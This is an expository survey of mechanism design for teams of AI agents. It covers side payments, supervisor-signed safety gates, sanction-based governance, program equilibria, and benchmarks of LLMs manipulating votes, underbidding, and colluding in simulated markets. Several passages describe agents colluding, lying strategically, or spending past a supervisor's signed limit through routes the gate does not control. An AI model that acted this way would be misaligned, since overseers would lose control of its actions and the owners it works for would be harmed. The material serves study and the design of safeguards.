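Suppose three agents, each representing a company, choose between x and y by majority vote. Compared with x, y is worth 1.5 more to company 1 and 1 less to each of companies 2 and 3. If every agent votes honestly, x wins. Now suppose agent 1 makes a binding promise to pay company 2 1.2 if y wins. If the other two agents vote honestly, company 2 gets 0 when agent 2 votes for x and −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 when it votes for y, so honest voting is no longer dominant for agent 2. If agent 2 votes for y, company 1 keeps 0.3, company 3 loses 1, and the three companies together are 0.5 worse off than with x.

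Secret ballots wouldn't prevent this, because the payment depends on the result, not on agent 2's vote. The vote is also no longer a choice between two outcomes, since "y with a payment" and "y without a payment" are different outcomes for both companies. It is still a Nash equilibrium for nobody to offer money and for everybody to vote honestly whatever they are offered, because an offer then achieves nothing. But this requires agent 2 to turn down a payment that would leave it better off.

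Private messages can have the same effect without money. Suppose the three agents vote on encryption and then on compression, and the designer's model assumes nobody learns anything about the first vote before the second. Company 1 would gain 5 from compression and lose 1 from encryption. Company 2 would gain 5 from encryption and lose 1 from compression, and company 3 opposes both. Honest voting is dominant in the model, and both proposals fail.

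Now suppose agent 1 can privately show agent 2 its first ballot, and agent 2 will support compression only if it sees a vote for encryption. Agent 1 gets 0 if it votes honestly. If it votes for encryption, both proposals pass and company 1 gains 5 − 1 = 4. Honest voting is therefore not a dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy has to be best against everything agent 2 might do, including supporting compression as agreed. This is true even though agent 2 has no reason to support compression after encryption has passed, unless the two expect to deal with each other again.

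### When votes with payments are stable

Payments can also improve the outcome. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, lets agents sign contracts before a vote that promise payments if a particular outcome wins. The main results concern a consensus rule, under which a default outcome stands unless every agent ranks the same alternative first. In one of Kavner's examples, five agents choose between a default and one alternative:

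| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payment if the alternative wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternative after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without payments, the default stands. With them, agent 5 gains 4 and nobody loses, so all five can vote for the alternative.

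Kavner proves that under the consensus rule the agents can always reach a stable arrangement of votes and payments, meaning that no group can change its own votes and the payments it makes in a way that helps one member and hurts none. The outcome always has the highest total value, and a simple algorithm finds suitable payments. For other rules that treat agents alike and respond positively to support, Kavner shows that any stable outcome must have the highest total value, but doesn't prove that a stable arrangement exists.

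In the earlier majority vote, no arrangement is stable. Each company's gains are relative to keeping x without payments. Companies 1 and 2 can secure 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 between them by adopting y, and so can companies 1 and 3. Companies 2 and 3 can secure 0 by keeping x. Since each company belongs to two pairs, satisfying every pair would take a total gain of at least (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.5. But the total is 0 under x and −0.5 under y, so some pair can always do better. Stability under the consensus rule depends on every agent having a veto.

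These results assume that something enforces the contracts, that agents value money in the same units as outcomes, and that outsiders vote honestly after a group changes its payments. Kavner shows that if outsiders keep their old votes instead, there may be no stable arrangement. The model also assumes that an agent joins any deal that doesn't hurt it. Kavner points out that an agent offered 1 while its partner gets 1,000 might hold out for another deal that gives it 2 and the partner 100.

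### Gates that block unsafe changes

Designers can also remove some of the actions available to agents. For example, if each vote carries a digital signature, an agent that passes it on can't alter it undetected. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) applies this idea to teams of AI agents that work on a shared product, using theorems checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

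Each agent can propose any change, but a joint change takes effect only if every party approves it, including a supervisor whose signed record must match the proposal exactly. An agent can make changes alone only if the supervisor has authorized it to. In both cases, the resulting product must satisfy a safety condition.

Gopinath proves that if the product is safe at the start, it stays safe whatever the agents propose, because every change that passes the gate leaves it safe. The proof doesn't depend on the agents' goals or on whether they understand the rules. The effect is the same as building a protocol from outcomes that are always acceptable.

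One of Gopinath's examples shows what the safety condition does not rule out. Two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor will sign only for totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2, the second gets autonomy, and the supervisor signs. The second agent then spends 6 on its own, while the supervisor's record still shows 2. The gate allows this because the total of 8 is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused to sign for it.

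The theorem covers only changes that pass through the gate. Gopinath states that it doesn't prove that a deployed system sends every action through the gate. If the second agent also had a company credit card that the gate didn't control, it could spend more than 10 without contradicting the proof.

The gate doesn't determine which safe outcome the agents will choose either. Suppose x is the current product, y and z are safe replacements, and a replacement needs everyone's vote. An agent with the ranking y > z > x should vote for y if the others do, but for z if they vote for z, so it has no dominant strategy, as we would expect from Gibbard's theorem. Each agent also has a veto, so one uncooperative agent can block every joint change. Gopinath gives a formal example of a system that satisfies the conditions for correctness but can never make a joint change.

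### Sanctions

A designer who can't block an action may be able to make it unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents through a public "governance graph". Its nodes are statuses such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and its edges specify which violations move an agent from one status to another and how the agent can recover. A component called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the Controller imposes the sanctions.

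In Pierucci and colleagues' model, when agent i departs from the prescribed behaviour, its payoff falls from uᵢ(a) to uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a), where a is the profile of actions and Sᵢ(a) is the sanction. The intended profile is a Nash equilibrium if the sanction is larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating alone. They also call compliance a dominant strategy, but their proof doesn't show this, because it covers only deviations while everyone else complies.

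The stag hunt shows the difference. Joint stag hunting is already an equilibrium, so suppose the designer adds a sanction of 1 for hunting hare:

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter gains nothing by deviating alone, so the sanction is larger than the gain. But if each hunter expects the other to hunt hare, both still hunt hare, and each now gets 2 instead of 3. Hunting stag is strictly better whatever the partner does only if the sanction is more than 3.

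The condition also depends on how often violations are detected. If the Oracle catches one violation in four, an agent that cares about its average payoff expects to lose only a quarter of the sanction, so the sanction would have to exceed 12. Pierucci and colleagues say the institution must be able to monitor, judge violations and enforce penalties, and they assume in their proof that it can do all three.

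Their claim that suitable sanctions make compliance the best response "regardless of internal preferences" is too strong. The designer needs an upper limit on what agents can gain from a violation, measured in the agents' own payoffs. If an agent's owner earns more from a violation than the fine, the agent will commit the violation and pay the fine. The proof also covers only one agent deviating at a time, so a group that deviates together and shares its gains may still profit.

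Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a companion paper whose title also begins *Institutional AI*. Pairs of language models ran competing firms that repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce, and the firms could collude by dividing the goods between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without governance and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with the governance graph. A written instruction not to collude, also tested in 90 runs, gave no reliable improvement. These results are evidence that enforced sanctions can change what the models do. The experiment didn't test whether an institution outside a simulation could detect collusion equally well or impose its penalties on the owners.

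### Programs that read each other

Agents may also be able to bind themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is a dominant strategy for both, so they get 1 each, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed letting each agent submit a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.

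If both agents submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. An agent that submits anything else faces a program that defects, so it gets at most 1. Neither can gain by deviating alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The agents must be able to see each other's programs, and something must guarantee that the programs they see are the ones that run.

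The program only compares two texts, so it doesn't need to analyze its opponent. But if one designer merely renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. For AI agents, the comparison would also have to include their instructions, since two copies of one model may serve different owners.

Programs of this kind can also support unequal deals. Suppose both agents submit a program that defects unless it meets its own copy. When it meets its copy, the program cooperates when playing for agent 1, but when playing for agent 2 it tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect. Agent 1 then gets 1.5 on average and agent 2 gets 3.5. This is also an equilibrium, because agent 1 would get at most 1 by submitting something else. Agents that can bind themselves may therefore have many equilibria to choose from, and they disagree about which is best.

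### Mediators that act for the agents

Monderer and Tennenholtz studied another form of commitment, in which each agent can either let a mediator act for it or choose its own action. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both authorise it, and defects on behalf of an agent that authorises it alone. The table shows agent 1's payoffs.

| | Agent 2 authorises | Agent 2 cooperates directly | Agent 2 defects directly |
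|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 authorises | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates directly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 defects directly | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Authorising the mediator is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, so it is a dominant strategy. If both agents play it, both cooperate. Neither agent is a dictator, because neither can make the other cooperate.

The mediator must do exactly what it has announced, and the agents must be unable to withdraw their authorisation. Abraham and colleagues replace a different kind of mediator with an exchange of messages. That kind only communicates with the agents, which still choose their own actions, so replacing it doesn't give them a way to bind themselves.

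### Why commitment doesn't contradict the theorems

The game with the mediator has four outcomes, one for each combination of cooperating and defecting. Both agents have a dominant strategy, and neither is a dictator. Gibbard's theorem allows this because the agents' preferences are fixed. The theorem implies only that some agent must lack a dominant strategy for some ranking of the four outcomes.

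In the stag hunt, the same mediator no longer gives agent 1 a dominant strategy, because its best choice depends on what agent 2 does. Here, cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare. If agent 2 authorises the mediator, agent 1 should too, because both then hunt stag and agent 1 gets 4. But if agent 2 hunts stag directly, agent 1 gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by authorising the mediator, which would make it hunt hare.

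Submitting a program is a strategy, so Gibbard's theorem also applies to protocols in which agents submit programs, no matter how those programs use each other's code.

Bad equilibria also remain. If agent 2 submits a program that always defects, agent 1 can't get a payoff of more than 1, so both submitting that program is an equilibrium. With the mediator, both defecting directly is still an equilibrium, since an agent who is the only one to authorise the mediator also gets a payoff of 1. Mutual defection isn't Pareto optimal, so neither form of commitment is a counterexample to Schmeidler and Hurwicz's impossibility result for two agents.

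## How AI agents behave when deviation pays

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that, under a rule without a dictator, some agent can sometimes gain by lying. To do so, the agent has to find the profitable lie and be willing to tell it. An honest vote doesn't show whether the agent missed the lie or chose not to tell it. This matters to designers because a more capable model may find a lie that an older one missed.

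### A test for strategic voting

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can separate the two explanations. Each test is an election with five voters and three to five options. The language model is given its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and then casts a ballot. The rule is plurality, Borda, Copeland, approval voting (each voter names a set of acceptable options) or instant runoff (the option with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated until one is left).

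The benchmark has 600 elections, and in exactly half of them the model can get a better result by lying. A program finds the best manipulation by trying every ballot the model could cast (at most 120) and computing the winner each time.

To apply the scoring to the format vote, suppose an agent ranks z > y > x, and x wins three-way ties as before.

| The other two vote | Agent votes | Winner | What the agent did |
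|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | z | x | Voted honestly and missed or declined a gain |
| x and y | y | y | Lied successfully |
| x and y | x | x | Lied without gaining, though it could have gained |
| x and z | z | z | Voted honestly with nothing to gain |
| x and z | y | x | Lied with nothing to gain, and lost by it |

An agent that often lies without gaining is trying to manipulate and failing. An honest vote is harder to interpret, so each election comes with four prompts. They ask the model to vote according to its true preferences, tell it to get the best winner it can, remind it that honest voting is important, or cast it as an expert in voting theory. If a model finds the profitable lie when told to get the best winner, but votes honestly when reminded about honesty, it was able to lie and declined. If it fails under every prompt, it probably can't find the lie. Even that conclusion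 would need care, because the test limits each answer to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for comparing 120 ballots.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to collect 9,600 answers from four language models, but their paper reports only what simple programs would do. A program that picks ballots at random improves its result in 22% of the elections where that is possible, and votes dishonestly in 93% of the elections where lying can't help. The benchmark therefore doesn't yet show how often language models manipulate, or what effect the prompts have.

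Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained smaller neural networks to manipulate elections with only limited information about the other votes (*Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, 2024). Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report that the study covered more than 100,000 networks and eight voting methods, and that the networks learned to manipulate Borda relatively easily but found instant runoff difficult. With full information, a random ballot succeeds in 30% of the manipulable elections under instant runoff, compared with 13% under Borda. So an agent that knows the other votes may still have many chances to profit from lying under a rule that is hard to manipulate with partial information.

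### Bidding when honesty is best

Auctions with a dominant strategy test an agent's competence. Honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction, so an agent that bids differently is normally making a mistake rather than a clever deviation.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, with an average shortfall of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 5.43. The right bidder still won all 60 auctions, so the models differed in their bids but not in who won.

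In the same study, pairs of agents negotiated over two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. The best joint result, 400, gives each agent all of its preferred good, while an even split of both goods gives 300. When the agents reached a deal, they averaged between 75% and 84% of the maximum, depending on the model and the message format. These agents had no dominant strategy, so their results are evidence of missed gains from trade but little evidence about honesty. In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The study is small, and both models come from the same family.

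Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, give a more detailed picture of why models miss. They ran second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values were whole dollar amounts from 0 to 49. Four older models all bid too little on average:

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
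| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

A bidder that underbids can lose an item it would otherwise have won at a profit. The last column shows an auction in which the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Staying in until the price reaches the bidder's value is an obviously dominant strategy in Li's sense, and the models came closer to playing it.

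The models also wrote short plans before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Bidding below value appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's plans for first-price auctions and 68% of its plans for second-price auctions. GPT-4o seems to have used the same rule of thumb in both without adjusting for the different payment rule.

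Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Under the standard description, the bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by only $0.03 on average. But even a capable model can fail to recognise a dominant strategy when the designer rewords the rules. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 when the same auction was described as one in which the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium bid for that format. The new wording didn't affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

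A model's explanation is weak evidence of whether it understood its options. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, their average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable overall improvement in the bids. The plans did predict the bids very well, so they are better evidence of what a model will do than of its reasons.

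### Honest reports when lying might pay

Results from matching markets are harder to interpret. In deferred acceptance, students rank schools and apply in that order, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for students. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the four older models put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only sends an application on to the next school cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

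*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models report their preferences honestly much more often than people do, both under deferred acceptance and under a variant that gives students better matches but isn't strategy-proof. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof but didn't always produce more honesty than the variant. The models' honesty therefore doesn't closely track whether they can gain by lying. An honest report under the variant could mean that the agent had nothing to gain, that it didn't find a profitable lie or that it chose not to tell one. Counting honest reports can't distinguish these cases, but calculating each agent's best available lie would show which agents had nothing to gain.

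### Cooperation when defection pays

The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to interpret because the dominant strategy, defecting, is easy to find.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested 15 models on 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios, each built around one of six simple games. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model chose for both sides without any communication between them. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all scenarios, including 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. The averages conceal large differences between models:

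| Model | Best joint outcome in Prisoner's Dilemmas | Best joint outcome in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

In the stag hunts, the best joint outcome is an equilibrium, so no agent could gain by deviating from it alone. GPT-5.2 still reached it in fewer than a third of the scenarios. Agents can fail to reach a safe equilibrium just because they don't expect each other to play it.

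When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time on average. Most of them can evidently find the profitable move, so failure to solve the game isn't the main reason they cooperate when the story is included.

The stories might still have obscured the payoffs, so the researchers also tested versions that included the numbers. Across the Prisoner's Dilemmas and the games of Chicken, this reduced the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5 models were among those whose scores fell by 15 to 30 points, which suggests that some of their cooperation depended on not having the payoffs spelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. These three give the clearest evidence of declining to defect, because they cooperated in most of the dilemmas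 and still did so when told exactly what defection would earn.

It is less clear that the models gave up anything they wanted. A model that reads about an arms race may care about the people the weapons would kill. Its preferences would then differ from the payoffs in the scenario, and cooperating could be its best choice. No owner had anything at stake either, and none of the models had instructions to put one company's interests first.

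In some cases, the models clearly did take a profitable deviation. Some games of Chicken included text describing either a binding contract or an exchange of messages. When told that the other driver would swerve, models often went straight, which is the best response. But both sides reasoned this way, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. The most successful addition overall was a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side. In tests on six models across all the games, it raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points.

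### What computational hardness protects

A designer might hope to make profitable lies too hard for agents to find. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) traces the idea to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who showed that finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard under a version of the Copeland rule. Bartholdi and Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote, which becomes instant runoff when there is one winner. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

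A voting rule that is hard to manipulate is useful only if its winner is still easy to compute. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) surveys the few rules known to combine an easily computed winner with NP-hard manipulation by a small group of voters.

NP-hardness offers no protection when there are only a few options, because a voter can try every ranking. Five formats have just 120. Trying them all becomes impractical only when there are many options, such as 20, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

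Even when finding a manipulation is NP-hard, the cases that come up may be easy, because NP-hardness describes the hardest cases. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested elections with several kinds of preferences, including some from real votes. In almost every one, a computer could easily find a manipulation for a single voter or prove that none existed.

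AI leaderboards are a recent example of the same gap. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each test dataset as a voter that ranks the competing models. A developer can "bribe" a dataset by training on it, which moves the developer's model to the top of that ranking. Finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to bribe is NP-hard under Borda. But if every dataset takes the same effort, the minimum number can be computed exactly for real leaderboards. On one with 24 datasets and 4,507 models, a typical model would have to train on 22 datasets to come first if the leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat the others, compared with 13 if it averages their scores. Ranking by how often models beat the others resists manipulation better because the developer has to corrupt more datasets, not because the calculation is hard.

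### How often an opportunity arises

The computational hardness of finding a profitable lie matters less if such lies are extremely rare. *The Geometry of Manipulation* gives a lower bound on how often such lies occur under rules that treat all outcomes alike. The bound implies that hardness can't hide profitable lies completely.

Mossel and Rácz removed the condition that the rule treat outcomes alike in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011). Let ε measure how far a rule is from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. With n voters and k ≥ 3 outcomes, the share of manipulable combinations of rankings is at least

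ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For three voters and three outcomes, the formula gives less than one in 10¹⁵⁰, while the true share for the format vote is one in six. It is useless as an estimate, but it shows that, for a fixed ε, the share can't shrink exponentially as the numbers of voters and outcomes grow.

The theorem also implies that a manipulator doesn't need to be clever. If we pick a combination of rankings and a voter at random, and shuffle four neighbouring outcomes in that voter's ranking, the chance that the voter gains has a lower bound of the same kind. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* proves a similar result for random lies when there are three outcomes.

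In the format vote, if all 216 combinations of rankings are equally likely and the other two agents vote honestly, a given agent can gain by lying in 2/27 of cases, or about 7%. An agent that votes at random picks the profitable lie a third of the time when one exists, so it gains in about 2.5% of all cases. An agent that knows the other votes and checks all three of its own possible votes will find every profitable lie, or about 74 in 1,000 votes.

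These figures depend on the rankings being random. Opportunities will be rarer if the companies usually agree and more common if they tend to split three ways.

### What a lie is worth

A voting rule may be easy to manipulate but give the manipulator little advantage. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this advantage by how many extra copies of its honest vote an agent would need to do at least as well as with its best lie. A rule's "manipulation leverage" is the number of extra copies that is enough in every election of a given size and remains enough if more are added.

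Suppose 101 agents choose a format by plurality, with x winning ties. Fifty vote for x, 50 vote for y, and the last agent has the ranking z > y > x. If it votes honestly for z, x wins, but it can make y win, which it prefers, by voting for y. To do as well honestly, it would need 50 extra votes for z, which would beat x and y by 51 to 50. The leverage of plurality with n voters is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. For instant runoff it is n − 1, so one lie among 101 voters can be worth 100 honest votes.

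Under Borda, the leverage is only m − 2, where m is the number of options, however many voters there are. With four options, two extra honest votes always get an agent a result at least as good as any lie would. Suppose an agent can make b win by lying, and let c be any option it ranks below b. A ballot can put b ahead of c by at most m − 1 points, and an honest ballot puts b ahead by at least one. The original honest ballot and m − 2 copies therefore favour b over c by at least m − 1 points, as much as any lie could. Since b beats c after the lie, c can't win with the extra honest votes either, and the agent gets b or something it ranks higher.

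Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats voters alike and lets every option win in some election, it can't do better than this for every number of voters. They describe this as a quantitative extension of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The measure is based on the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a lie is worth that many votes. It also doesn't show how much the agent values the better outcome.

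A voting rule that is harder to manipulate can also give a successful manipulator more to gain. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit's networks manipulated Borda more easily than instant runoff, but when there are many voters, a successful lie can be worth far more under instant runoff. A designer who chooses instant runoff because it is hard to manipulate is relying on the agents' limitations, whereas Borda's limit on the value of a lie holds however capable the agents are.

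### Why difficulty protects less as agents improve

An agent that can write and run code can search for a profitable vote instead of reasoning its way to one. The exhaustive search in Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark is a short program that finds the best lie whenever the other ballots are known. For small groups choosing among a few options, the main obstacle is then learning the other ballots. Agents that run on the same model may be able to predict them by considering how they would vote in another agent's position. This is a guess, and none of the experiments here tests it.

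Better models should make strategy-proof protocols work more reliably, because they are better at identifying the best strategy, which in these protocols is honesty. The newer models made fewer bidding errors than the older ones, which fits this. But the same improvement should also help agents find profitable lies when a protocol isn't strategy-proof. An upgrade that makes a company's agents more honest in its auctions may therefore also make them less honest in its votes.

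Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its willingness to cooperate, and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in almost every Prisoner's Dilemma. But a company that tells its agent to get the best possible format in effect gives it the benchmark's strategic prompt.

Before relying on agents' honesty, a designer can test them in a vote where a particular lie is known to get the liar a better result, and vary their instructions. If the agents lie successfully only when told to pursue the best result, they are able to deviate, and their honesty depends on what their owners ask for. If they don't lie successfully even then, they may be safe for now, but the designer would have to repeat the test whenever an owner changed the model, gave it new tools or let it see more of the other votes.
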